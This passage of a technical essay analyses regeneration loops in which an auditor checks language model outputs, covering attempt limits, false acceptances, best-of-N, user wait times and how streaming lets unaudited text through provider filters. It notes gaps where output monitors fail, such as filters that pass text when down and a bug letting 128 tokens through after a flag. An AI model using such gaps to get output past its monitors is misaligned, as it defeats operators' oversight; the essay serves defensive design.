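The ceiling depends on the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so a strong model can have a higher ceiling even when the tests miss a larger share of its mistakes. Iyengar found that the tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. Suppose those rates apply to a strong model that gets 10% of its programs wrong and a weak model that gets 90% wrong. If the tests accept every correct program, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is about 3% for the strong model and 12% for the weak one. The strong model's ceiling is higher because it writes far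 fewer wrong programs.

### When another attempt stops paying

Suppose a good answer is worth $v$, a bad one costs $\ell$, an attempt costs $c$ and a refusal counts as zero. Emadi shows that raising the limit from $n$ to $n+1$ changes the expected value by

$$(1-a)^n\left[v(1-b)s - \ell bf - c\right]$$

The first factor is the probability that the loop reaches the extra attempt. The bracketed term is the value of making that attempt, which is the same for every $n$. So if an operator knew exactly how hard a prompt was, the best limit would be either zero or infinity.

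In Emadi's invented example, 20% of responses are good, the auditor accepts 90% of good responses and 5% of bad ones, and the loss $\ell$ from a bad answer is five times the value of a good one. The bracket is then −0.02 even if compute is free, so the operator does best not to ask the model at all. Many benchmarks give both wrong and missing answers a score of zero, which amounts to setting $\ell$ to zero and makes extra attempts look harmless.

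A finite limit greater than zero makes sense because the operator doesn't know how hard a prompt is. The first attempt is usually worth making because most prompts are easy. Each rejection is further evidence that the prompt is hard, and eventually the expected harm from another attempt outweighs the expected benefit.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* tests this on HumanEval. A correct program scored 1 point, finding no acceptable program scored 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. For each limit up to 200 attempts, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan replayed the recorded programs in 1,000 random orders and averaged the score. They deducted no points for compute.

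The best limit was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four plotted models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The running workload gives a similar result, with a best limit of two at a penalty of 4.

The cause was the mix of easy and hard tasks. The models solved most easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mainly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. As the number of attempts grew, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best limits at low penalties were much higher. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found no intuitive reason for the difference, so an operator can't assume that a limit that suits one model will suit another.

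They also calculated the best limit for their two classes of task, easy and hard, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The model succeeds in 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If compute is free, the best limit under these assumptions is three attempts when the harm from a wrong program is 0.7 times the benefit of a correct one, two when they are equal, one when the harm is twice the benefit, and zero when it is ten times the benefit.

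These tests had a much higher false acceptance rate than the auditor in the running workload, and the models are now old. A current model would solve more of these tasks on the first attempt, leaving fewer to retry. The argument still applies to any workload in which some prompts are much harder than others and the auditor sometimes accepts bad responses.

### First acceptance or best of N

The loop stops at the first response the auditor accepts. If the auditor returns a score, the operator can instead generate a fixed number of responses, $N$, and deliver the one with the highest score. (DSPy's BestOfN, despite its name, does not work this way.)

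*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods mathematically. With a scoring auditor, the operator can set the acceptance threshold anywhere, and a stricter threshold lowers both $s$ and $f$. Plotting $s$ against $f$ for every threshold gives the auditor's ROC curve. For a given prompt, this curve and the model's share of good responses determine the accuracy of either method.

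They proved that stopping at the first acceptance is at least as accurate as best of $N$ when both use the same average number of attempts. This requires a concave ROC curve, meaning that each loosening of the threshold lets in fewer good responses per bad one. Suppose half of a model's responses are good and the auditor is perfect. Best of two gives a good answer 75% of the time. Regenerating until the auditor accepts also averages two attempts, but always gives a good answer. It stops after one attempt when the first response is good, which offsets the extra attempts it needs when the first responses are bad.

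With enough compute the advantage disappears, because both methods approach the same ceiling. That ceiling depends on how much more likely good responses are than bad ones to get the highest scores. If some good responses score above every bad one, the ceiling is 100%. If the highest-scoring bad responses look the same as the highest-scoring good ones, neither a stricter threshold nor more attempts will filter out the bad ones.

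Results at low compute can't show where this ceiling is. A loose threshold rejects only the worst responses, so early results depend on how the auditor scores those, while the ceiling depends on how it scores the best. Dorner and colleagues proved that, even with a concave curve, the same early results can be followed by perfect accuracy or by no further gain. On one school maths question, best of $N$ gave almost the same accuracy with every auditor they tried for up to three responses, but accuracy varied between auditors beyond that.

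They tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and auditors. An auditor reasoned about each answer and scored it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and they averaged the scores. The theory's predictions closely matched the accuracy on individual questions. They then ran both methods on all of GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of maths problems, using Qwen3-1.7B to generate the answers. Stopping at the first acceptance was more accurate than the other method for the same average number of attempts, but the gap closed as compute increased. In these runs they capped the loop at 25 attempts and counted a missing answer as wrong.

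Iyengar found a related saving on competitive programming problems. If the operator generates a fixed number of programs and picks one at random from those that pass, it is no more likely to be correct than the first one that passes. Stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate with 5 to 25% less of the budget. Using what was saved on problems that were still unsolved raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

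Picking the highest score can work better than accepting anything above a threshold, but only if the top scores are reliable. Iyengar tested this with Weaver, a system that combines many weak judges into one score. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by language model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, less than the 46 to 49% achieved when the choice used a single judge call per answer.

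The best threshold also depends on the attempt limit. In Iyengar's study, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software issues on its first try. When a language model auditor had to give the patch at least a 50% chance of being right, this fell to 25.1%, because the auditor rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. Iyengar's method for choosing settings used no auditor with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. It counted wrong and missing patches as equally bad. An operator who considers a wrong patch worse than a missing one may want an auditor even with a single attempt.

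### Auditors that repeat their mistakes

The table for the running workload assumes that the auditor has the same 5% chance of accepting any bad response. Suppose instead that it accepts every bad response on 5% of the hard prompts and none on the rest. The average false acceptance rate is still 5%, and a single attempt still delivers bad answers to 0.57% of all prompts. But without a limit on attempts, the figure stays at 0.57% instead of rising to 5.1%, because on prompts where the auditor accepts bad responses, the first attempt is usually bad and gets accepted, and on the rest, further attempts never deliver a bad answer.

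A test of first attempts can't distinguish these two auditors, even though regeneration is safe with only one of them. Real auditors probably fall between the two. The unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* were unreliable on some tasks and sound on others, yet the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts.

Repeated mistakes also limit the benefit of checking each response more than once. Iyengar showed mathematically that a majority vote of several judges lowers a task's accuracy ceiling only when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Using nine votes instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, while the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, nine votes raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions and the average from 57% to 64%.

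The extra votes on GPQA added 1.2 percentage points to the success rate with four candidate answers and 3.3 points with 16. With few attempts, the main risk is that the model hasn't yet produced a good answer, and a better auditor can't help with that. Iyengar proved that the success lost to false acceptances is at most the number of attempts times the average false acceptance rate. At a rate of 1%, three attempts lose at most 3 percentage points, but the bound for 100 attempts is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

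### Abandoning hard prompts

The limits discussed so far are the same for every prompt. An operator who has some idea of which prompts are hard could give them more attempts or fewer, and many researchers choose more. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute between prompts and found at least 13 that gave the hardest prompts the most attempts.

If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each attempt, adding one more to $k$ planned attempts raises the chance of solving it by $p(1-p)^k$. This gain is largest when $p = 1/(k+1)$. With three attempts already planned, a fourth adds 10.5 percentage points for a prompt with a 25% solve rate, but only about 1 point at a rate of 1% and 0.1 at a rate of 90%. Prompts of moderate difficulty therefore gain the most, and the best plan gives few or no attempts to prompts that are very unlikely to be solved within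 the budget.

Bae tested this on stored samples from language models, mostly for maths and programming problems. Bae compared giving every problem the same number of attempts with the best possible division of the same total, an average of 16 per problem. On workloads the models mostly solved, the best rule that favoured hard problems achieved at least half of the possible improvement. On hard workloads it achieved at most 13%, even when it used the true solve rates.

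These plans fix the number of attempts in advance. With an auditor, the operator can instead choose which prompt to try next after each verdict, and should pick the unanswered prompt with the highest chance of success. If the operator knows nothing that distinguishes the prompts, each unanswered prompt should get one attempt in turn, which amounts to the same limit for all.

Bae used a related model's past results on the same maths problems to decide which ones to attempt next. With a perfect auditor, this raised the share solved by Pythia-1.4B, a small and weak model, from 14% to 27%. Difficulty ratings by Gemini and Claude, based on the text of the problems, added at most 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia models. The ratings predicted difficulty better for strong models. Past results exist for benchmarks and regression tests, which repeat the same inputs, but rarely for new questions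 from users.

The benefit also depends on the auditor making few false acceptances. On the hard workloads, a false acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of the gain and a rate of 5% removed nearly all of it, while a false rejection rate of 20% did little or no harm. A prompt leaves the queue once the auditor accepts an answer, even a wrong one. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, an unsolvable prompt has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. This saves the compute that further attempts would use, but it delivers wrong answers.

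A stricter threshold may not solve this. Bae set the thresholds of reward models, which are trained to score answers, so that they accepted 1% of wrong answers. On hard maths and science problems, the models then accepted only 2 to 15% of correct answers. For prompts like these, giving up early is probably better than using a strict auditor and a high limit on attempts.

### Auditors with no false acceptances

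A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the proof is valid, barring bugs in the checker. The false acceptance rate $f$ is then zero, and so is $bf/a$. More attempts can only turn missing proofs into valid ones, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%.

False rejections matter less here, because the model can keep trying until it writes a valid proof that the checker accepts. This fails only if the checker rejects every valid proof the model can write, for instance because each takes too long to check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* mentions this possibility but leaves open whether it happens in practice.

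The limit then depends only on compute and time. With acceptance rate $a$ and a cost of $c$ per attempt, an accepted proof costs $c/a$ on average, so the operator should continue while this is less than the cost of having no answer. If the auditor in the running workload made no false acceptances, a hard prompt would need 21 attempts on average. An operator who pays 1 cent per attempt should continue if an unanswered prompt costs more than 21 cents. A limit is still necessary because the model may be unable to solve some prompts, and after enough failures this becomes the most likely explanation.

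The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If a person or a model mistranslated the problem into formal language, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and regenerating can again deliver bad answers. Unit tests have a similar but usually much wider gap between what they check and what the user wanted.

### Choosing the limit

Let $B$ be the cost of a bad answer, $R$ the cost of no answer and $c$ the cost of an attempt, all compared with a good answer. $R$ depends on what the user gets at the limit, and a useful fallback makes it smaller. Another attempt is worth making if

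$$a_k R > h_k B + c$$

where $a_k$ is the probability that the auditor accepts attempt $k$, given that it rejected all the earlier ones, and $h_k$ is the probability that it accepts a bad response on that attempt. If compute is cheap enough to ignore, this becomes a simple rule: continue while the share of bad responses among those accepted on the next attempt is below $R/B$.

| Attempt | Prompts that reach it | Share of accepted responses that are bad | Worth making if a bad answer costs less than |
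|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.7% | 150 times no answer |
| Second | 15.2% | 6.6% | 15 times |
| Third | 8.6% | 33% | 3 times |
| Fourth | 7.4% | 48% | 2.1 times |
| Later | 6.7% or fewer | about 50% | 2 times |

Each limit is best over a wide range of harm ratios, so rough estimates of harm are usually enough to choose one. In the running workload, two attempts is the best limit when a bad answer does between 3 and 15 times as much harm as no answer.

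To find the limit for a real workload:

1. Estimate $B$, $R$ and $c$ in the same unit. If users can easily spot a bad answer and ask again, $B$ may be close to $R$. If they act on it without checking, $B$ can be far larger.
2. Run the same pilot as for the compute estimate, but have people label the accepted responses as good or bad. The rejected ones need no labels because users never see them.
3. Calculate the results for each limit. If the auditor accepted $m$ of $n$ attempts at a prompt, and $w$ of those accepted were bad, the probability of no answer under limit $K$ is $U = \binom{n-m}{K}/\binom{n}{K}$. The probability of a bad answer is $(w/m)(1-U)$, or zero if $m$ is zero. With ten attempts, two acceptances, one of them bad, and a limit of three, these are 47% and 27%.
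4. Average over all prompts, add up $R$ times the unanswered share, $B$ times the bad share and $c$ times the expected attempts, and choose the limit with the lowest total. Include a limit of zero, which sends every prompt straight to the fallback.
5. Repeat the calculation with a pessimistic estimate of the bad share. A pilot with no bad answers among 300 accepted ones is still consistent with a rate of up to 1%. If the best limit changes, label more responses or choose the lower limit.

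Calculating each prompt separately, as in the compute estimate, also accounts for any mistakes the auditor repeats on the same prompt.

Suppose that in the running workload an unanswered prompt costs 50 cents because a person has to deal with it, a bad answer costs $5 and each attempt costs 1 cent. The average cost per prompt is then 11.4 cents with a limit of one attempt, 10.5 with two, 11.9 with three and 27.5 with no limit. A limit of two is best, though only slightly better than one.

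Separate limits for each class can save much more. If the operator could recognise the hard prompts in advance, the best choice would be to send them all straight to a person and run the loop on the easy ones without a limit. The average cost would fall to 6.4 cents, and about 0.1% of all prompts would get bad answers.

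## Waiting for the audit and the loss of streaming

Limiting the number of attempts reduces both cost and the number of bad answers, but even a single audited attempt makes the user wait for the last token and the verdict. In the example workload, the first token arrives 0.5 seconds after the request, the last at 5.5 seconds and the verdict at 5.8. If the operator streams the response anyway, the user sees unaudited text for 5.3 seconds before the verdict. The software can clear a rejected response from the screen, but the user may already have read, copied or acted on it.

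Auditing the first half of a response early doesn't remove the problem, because the mistake can come at the end. Advice on mixing cleaning products, for example, may be harmless until the final step.

### How long the loop takes

Suppose the operator shows only accepted responses and runs the attempts one after another. The user then waits

$$W = N\left(t_1 + \frac{L}{w} + t_a\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $t_1$ the time to first token, $L$ the length of the response in tokens, $w$ the writing speed and $t_a$ the time for an audit. In the running workload the bracket is 5.8 seconds.

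| Attempt limit | Average wait | Median | 95th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 s | 5.8 s | 5.8 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 | 6.7 s | 5.8 s | 11.6 s | 11.6 s |
| 3 | 7.2 s | 5.8 s | 17.4 s | 17.4 s |
| None | 11.7 s | 5.8 s | 40.6 s | no maximum |

These figures include users who reach the limit without an accepted response, but not the time it takes to produce a fallback for them.

Few users wait close to the 11.7-second average for the unlimited loop. That figure combines an average of 6.2 seconds for easy prompts with 61 seconds for hard ones, and 91% of users wait less than the overall average. One user in twenty waits longer than 40.6 seconds, and one in a hundred waits at least 139 seconds. The chance of a long wait rises with the number of questions, so a user who asks ten unrelated questions has a 40% chance of waiting more than 40.6 seconds for at least one answer.

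Users who wait longest also get the worst answers, because most prompts that reach the later attempts are hard. With a limit of three attempts, 8.6% of users wait the full 17.4 seconds, and 86% of those users then get the fallback. Compared with the unlimited loop, this limit cuts the average wait by 39% and the 95th percentile by 57%, so an operator who looks only at averages will underestimate how much it shortens long waits.

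The same arithmetic gives the number of attempts that fit within a maximum wait. In this workload, 10 seconds allows one attempt and 20 seconds allows three. On a busy server, where some attempts take longer than others, a deadline in seconds works better than a fixed number of attempts. Before each new attempt, the software checks whether enough time remains for a typical one and uses the fallback if it doesn't.

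### How long people will wait

Usability guidelines have long relied on three thresholds. A delay of about 0.1 seconds feels instant, one of about 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's thinking, and after about 10 seconds attention drifts. One audited attempt takes between 1 and 10 seconds, and a second attempt pushes the wait past 10 seconds. *Wait for It* (2026), a paper on assistants in virtual reality, reviews similar evidence from other kinds of software. Delays of more than 2 seconds are widely considered unacceptable in many interactive settings. People searching the web on a phone tolerate about four times as much delay as people at a desktop, but their tolerance drops sharply somewhere beyond 7 to 10 seconds.

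People seem more patient with language models. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, delaying the first token by 2, 9 or 20 seconds and then streaming the text at 25 tokens a second. Participants sent about the same number of prompts at each delay, and their reported frustration and trust didn't differ significantly. They rated the responses slightly less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and most useful after 9.

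About 27% of participants noticed the delay when it lasted 2 seconds, 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the model was thinking, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. At 20 seconds, more of them worried about a fault, and one wondered whether the internet connection had dropped.

These results probably overstate how long customers would wait. The participants were paid to finish the tasks and had no deadline. Each also got roughly the same delay every time, whereas a regeneration loop usually takes 5.8 seconds and occasionally several times that. Tan and colleagues cite research suggesting that responses much slower or faster than users have come to expect can reduce their confidence.

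Reading a delay as careful thought is a particular problem for this loop. If users of an audited chatbot judge answers as the participants did, they will give extra credit to the late ones, which least deserve it.

Moving progress indicators can make a wait feel shorter, according to *Wait for It*, though not in every setting. The system can't show an accurate progress bar here, because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a prompt will need, but it can truthfully show a label such as "checking the answer".

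### Spoken conversation

Spoken conversation leaves far less time for an audit. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) reviews studies of recorded conversations in which the median gap between speakers was often under 300 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development* puts the typical gap at about 200 milliseconds and mentions a study of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds. People need 600 to 800 milliseconds just to name a picture, so they must plan their reply while the other person is still talking. An auditor can't start early in this way, because the response it judges doesn't exist yet.

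*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* notes that a gap of more than 700 milliseconds may signal to listeners that a reply will be unwelcome or unexpected. For spoken virtual agents, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) cites research in which replies began to feel unnatural after 2 seconds and silences of more than 4 seconds could disrupt the conversation.

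*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes clinical voice agents with a target of about one second between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the reply. Detecting that the user has finished and transcribing the words takes 150 to 300 milliseconds, and producing the first audio takes another 100 to 200. That leaves about 500 milliseconds for the language model to produce its first token, and no time for an audit.

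With these conversion times, a voice agent in the running workload that held each complete answer for auditing would stay silent for at least six seconds. Auditing only an opening sentence of 12 tokens would cut the silence to between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds, if that audit also took 0.3 seconds. The operator can fill some of the silence with a stock phrase such as "let me check", much as people do when they pause to think. The phrase needs no audit because the operator wrote it in advance.

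### Auditing ahead of the reader

Once some text is on the screen, the reader is much slower than the model. At 240 words a minute and four tokens for every three words, a person reads 5.3 tokens a second, one-fifteenth of the model's writing speed in the running workload. The 400-token answer takes 5 seconds to write and 75 seconds to read.

Two systems for serving language models use this difference to share hardware between users. *Andes* (2024) divides the user's experience into a wait for the first token and a reading phase, and assumes no benefit from text arriving faster than the user reads. *TokenFlow* (2025) assumes the user reads tokens from a buffer at a fixed speed, and applies a penalty whenever the buffer runs empty. In both systems, the server can delay a user's later tokens without interrupting the reader, as long as enough unread text remains.

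An operator can use the same spare time for audits. Suppose the software holds back the first 40 tokens until an auditor has passed them. The model finishes writing them at 1.0 seconds, and a 0.3-second audit delays their appearance to 1.3 seconds. The user needs 7.5 seconds to read them and finishes at 8.8 seconds, 3 seconds after the auditor could have judged the entire response. The user therefore notices the delay only at the opening. Each extra token on the screen gives the auditor another 0.19 seconds while the user reads it, and the model needs only 0.0125 seconds to write the next one.

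The calculation assumes that people read from top to bottom at a steady pace, but many skim or go straight to a block of code. *Eloquent* (2024) notes that Andes and Google's Bard released text at human reading speed, which makes the display smoother but less immediate. The same method would stop skimmers from reading text before the auditor has checked it, but it would annoy fast readers.

### Three release rules

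The table compares the three rules on the running workload, with the same 40-token first chunk as above.

| Release rule | First visible text | What the user may see | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 5.8 s | only responses the auditor accepted | the model tries again out of sight |
| Hold each chunk | 1.3 s | accepted chunks, including the start of a response that fails later | the response stops, or the model continues from the accepted text |
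| Show at once and withdraw | 0.5 s | every response, good or bad | the text disappears, and another response may replace it |

**Holding the whole response** until the auditor accepts it hides rejected text and regenerations from the user. The calculations in the earlier sections assume this rule. It doesn't stop false acceptances, and it works only if the software also holds the response when the auditor fails to run. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older guide, describes a service that completes a request without filtering if the filter is down or too slow, and reports this in an error field. An application that never reads the field would show unaudited text while its operator believed that everything had passed.

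An operator can hold each chunk of a response until the auditor accepts it. Microsoft and Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, do this by default when customers stream. The user never sees a rejected chunk, but an early chunk can pass before the auditor can tell what comes later. If the fifth chunk fails, the user already has the first four, and a new response might contradict them. The operator has to continue from the accepted text, stop there or withdraw it. The next section covers methods that affect how well an auditor can judge a partial response.

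**Showing each response at once and withdrawing it if the auditor rejects it** keeps the full speed of streaming, but the auditor then controls only how long a response stays on the screen. In the running workload, 11.3% of users would be shown a bad first response, as many as with no auditor. The answer would then disappear for 15.2% of users, including 4.4% whose answer was good. Regenerating exposes users to more bad responses. With a limit of three, a hard prompt puts an average of 2.6 on the screen.

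These figures may overstate the harm, because people read slowly. At 240 words a minute, a user who starts at 0.5 seconds has read about 21 words when the verdict arrives at 5.8 seconds. The system could plausibly withdraw a mistake near the end of a long answer before the user reaches it. It is much less likely to withdraw a wrong opening sentence in time, and that sentence often contains the answer.

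### What providers offer

The major providers document both the option of streaming output before checks finish and its risk. In the streaming mode described in *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's guide to its guardrails library, checks on the prompt still run before the model starts writing. Checks on the output run alongside the stream, so violating content "may briefly appear" before they trigger. OpenAI recommends this mode for low-risk applications where delay matters, and the default blocking mode where compliance is critical.

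Microsoft's *Content streaming* calls its version the Asynchronous Filter. Customers once needed Microsoft's approval to use it, but now all of them can turn it on. The service sends each token immediately and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or more than half of an answer in the running workload. The model generates them in about three seconds, while a typical reader reads 12 words. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song and sees the first few words before the filter for copyrighted text stops the stream.

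While the stream runs, Microsoft also reports how far into the text it has checked. An application could use this to grey out the unchecked part or disable the copy button until the check catches up. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for internal developer tools and creative writing, and the buffered default for public chatbots in regulated industries.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a similar choice in Amazon Bedrock. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock blocks the chunks that come after it has identified a problem. It can't mask sensitive information in this mode, because masking a phone number, for example, means replacing it before the text leaves the server. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes a toolkit in which one setting controls whether the user gets each chunk before or after it is checked. By default, the user gets it before.

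These services stop the stream but don't retract text they have already sent, so the application has to remove it from the screen. Microsoft tells customers to build this removal and to avoid the asynchronous mode if they can't. *The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a blog post on tianpan.co, recommends removing the passage visibly, so that the user knows something was wrong with it. That seems right when the user may already have read the passage, because they would still believe it if it vanished without explanation.

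Streaming can also disable the regeneration loop. Portkey, a gateway that passes requests to models, audits a streamed response only after it has the whole text. By then the user has the text too, so Portkey doesn't retry, fall back or deny the response, which it can do when streaming is off. It appends the verdict to the stream and leaves any further action to the developer's code.

### Holding back only suspicious requests

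An operator can apply different rules to different users. OpenAI's API normally streams responses when the customer requests it, but OpenAI may delay the stream for a user who appears to be violating its policies while it runs additional checks. Streaming begins if the response passes; otherwise the request stops and the user sees no tokens. OpenAI doesn't generate another response, so this is the hold-everything rule with a limit of one attempt.

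The customer attaches a stable, anonymous identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can restrict one person rather than the whole company's traffic. OpenAI currently restricts identifiers mainly for suspicious biological or chemical activity. It describes delayed streaming as an initial measure, milder than blocking, and advises developers to show a loading spinner during the delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar pauses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, and says that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

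Selective holding adds little to the average wait when few requests need it, but its benefit depends on choosing the right responses to hold. If the operator in the example workload held 1% of responses for one audited attempt and streamed the rest, the average time to first visible text would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 seconds.

Suppose instead that the operator can recognise the hard prompts, holds those for one audited attempt and streams the easy ones without an audit. Ninety per cent of users see text after 0.5 seconds, and 2.3% of all users get a bad answer. With no auditing, 11.3% would get one. Auditing everyone once would reduce that to 0.57%, but everyone would wait 5.8 seconds. Delaying a tenth of users therefore provides most of the protection, as long as the operator can identify the hard prompts before the model answers. OpenAI's system relies partly on a user's earlier behaviour,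 which won't identify someone whose first request is harmful.

### Where withdrawal fails

Withdrawing text works only when a person is reading it on a screen that the application controls, and even then it is incomplete because people copy text. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 90% of participants copied something from the chat at least once, and clearing the chat window wouldn't remove those copies.

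An operator has even less control over speech than over text. A voice agent can interrupt itself to correct a mistake, but the listener has already heard it and had no chance to skip it. Playback does leave time to audit everything after the opening. At 150 words a minute, the 400-token answer takes two minutes to speak, so an agent that checks each sentence before speaking it can easily stay ahead. For speech, holding each chunk until it passes the audit is usually the only rule that is both fast enough and safe enough.

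Releasing a tool call before the audit is worse than releasing text, because a tool call tells other software to do something, such as send an email or issue a refund, and deleting the output afterwards doesn't undo the action. Holding the call for the audit adds only 0.3 seconds in the running workload, since the software can't run a half-written call anyway.

An agent often needs the result of one tool call before it can write the rest of its response, so the operator has to audit each call before it runs rather than wait for a verdict on the whole response. Regeneration can also repeat actions. If the first attempt sent an email and the auditor then rejected the final message, a second attempt may send the email again. The operator should show each new attempt which actions have already happened, or regenerate only the text that follows them.

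The same applies to any program that reads the output. It may have stored a record, started a build or passed the text to another model before the verdict arrives, and few programs can undo that on request. Some won't receive the verdict at all. Portkey, for example, omits it from the stream by default to keep strictly to OpenAI's format, and a developer has to turn that setting off to receive it. Most such programs gain nothing from getting part of a response early, so the natural rule is to hold the whole response until the auditor accepts it.

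Some outputs can't be held back for an audit or withdrawn after it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, point out that filtering may be unacceptable when a model gives instructions to a robot or a car. A late instruction can be as dangerous as a wrong one, and a car can't undo a turn it has already made. They propose searching for harmful behaviour before deployment instead, which adds no delay when the model answers.

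### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer, and many products hide it, so their users already wait even without an auditor. Tan and colleagues chose their 20-second delay partly because it is realistic for such models.

If the model in the running workload first writes 1,200 tokens of hidden reasoning, which takes 15 seconds, the user sees the first text after 15.5 seconds with unaudited streaming and after 20.8 seconds with one audited attempt. The audit still adds 5.3 seconds, but the wait is now only a third longer, instead of almost twelve times as long as it was without the reasoning. An operator who runs a reasoning model therefore loses much less by holding the answer until it passes the audit.

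Each rejection, however, adds a much longer delay if every attempt repeats the reasoning, because the model then writes 1,600 tokens per attempt instead of 400. With a limit of three attempts, the average wait rises from 7.2 to 25.7 seconds, and the longest from 17.4 to 62.4. Without a limit, one user in twenty waits more than 145 seconds.

If the provider allows it, the operator can keep the reasoning and regenerate only the answer. Later attempts would then take about 5.8 seconds each, and the longest wait with a limit of three attempts would fall to about 32 seconds. This suits a response with the wrong format or tone, but it won't help much if the mistake is in the reasoning, because the model would start each new answer from the same wrong conclusion.

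Some products show the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, while the user waits. This text can contain the same passage the auditor would reject in the answer, so an operator who holds the answer for audit but streams the reasoning still shows users unaudited text.

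## Auditing the response while it streams

An operator who holds each chunk until the auditor accepts it can show the first text within about a second without displaying any rejected text. But the auditor then has to judge an unfinished response, usually many times, and each extra verdict is another chance to wrongly stop a good response.

### The hidden buffer

The software places a buffer between the model and the user.

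1. The model writes into the buffer, which the user can't see.
2. When a chunk is complete, the software sends it to the auditor, usually with the prompt and some or all of the earlier text.
3. The model writes the next chunk while the auditor works.
4. If the auditor accepts the chunk, the software moves it to the screen. If not, the software stops the model and deletes whatever is still in the buffer.

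Yu and colleagues built their auditor, SentGuard, around such a buffer. SentGuard is a language model with 4 billion parameters that reads the prompt and the response so far and writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by its reasons. The verdict comes first so that the software can act on it without waiting for the reasons.

The stop in step 4 needs testing as much as the auditor does. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports trials of an early version of Anthropic's streaming auditor in which a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the auditor had flagged a response. In the running workload, 128 tokens would be almost a third of an answer.

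### How much delay the audits add

Step 3 is where the time is saved. Let $M$ be the number of chunks, with $L$, $w$ and $t_a$ again standing for response length, writing speed and audit time. Yu and colleagues compare three arrangements, counting from the moment the model starts to write:

$$T_{\text{whole}} = \frac{L}{w} + t_a \qquad T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{L}{w} + M t_a \qquad T_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{L}{w} + (M-1)\Delta + t_a$$

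$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; t_a - \frac{L}{Mw}\right)$$

The first is a single audit at the end. In the second, the model pauses after every chunk until the verdict arrives. In the third, the model keeps writing during each audit, so an audit causes a wait only if it takes longer than writing the next chunk. $\Delta$ is the length of that wait. The last audit always adds its full time because the model has nothing left to write.

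Yu and colleagues applied these formulas to recorded responses, which averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. SentGuard took an average of 36 milliseconds per audit, so pausing for each one adds 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the audits, they add only 36 milliseconds at any speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because even at 160 the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write a chunk.

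At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, so each audit except the last causes a wait of 4.75 milliseconds. The formula gives an added delay of 107.25 milliseconds for the 15 waits and the final audit. Yu and colleagues give 102.5 milliseconds, which is the result for 14 waits. The error makes no practical difference, since both figures are less than a fifth of 576 milliseconds.

The calculation uses average times, but heavy load or running on another machine may delay a real auditor. The running workload leaves time for such delays, because the model takes 125 milliseconds to write ten tokens and SentGuard would need only 36 milliseconds of that time. The table applies the same formulas to that workload and adds the half-second before the first token.

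| Arrangement | First visible text | Last text visible |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.50 s | 5.50 s |
| 10-token chunks, 36 ms audits, model pauses | 0.66 s | 6.94 s |
| 10-token chunks, 36 ms audits, overlapping | 0.66 s | 5.54 s |
| 10-token chunks, 300 ms audits, overlapping | 0.93 s | 12.63 s |
| 25-token chunks, 300 ms audits, overlapping | 1.11 s | 5.80 s |
| Whole response, one 300 ms audit | 5.80 s | 5.80 s |

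With the workload's 0.3-second auditor, 10-token chunks are too short, because they reach the buffer faster than the auditor can check them. A chunk needs at least $w t_a$ tokens, or 24 here, for its audit to finish by the time the next chunk has been generated. Someone reading the answer would hardly notice the delay, because text would still appear six times as fast as they read, but a program waiting for the end of the response would wait more than twice as long.

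### What the auditor reads with each chunk

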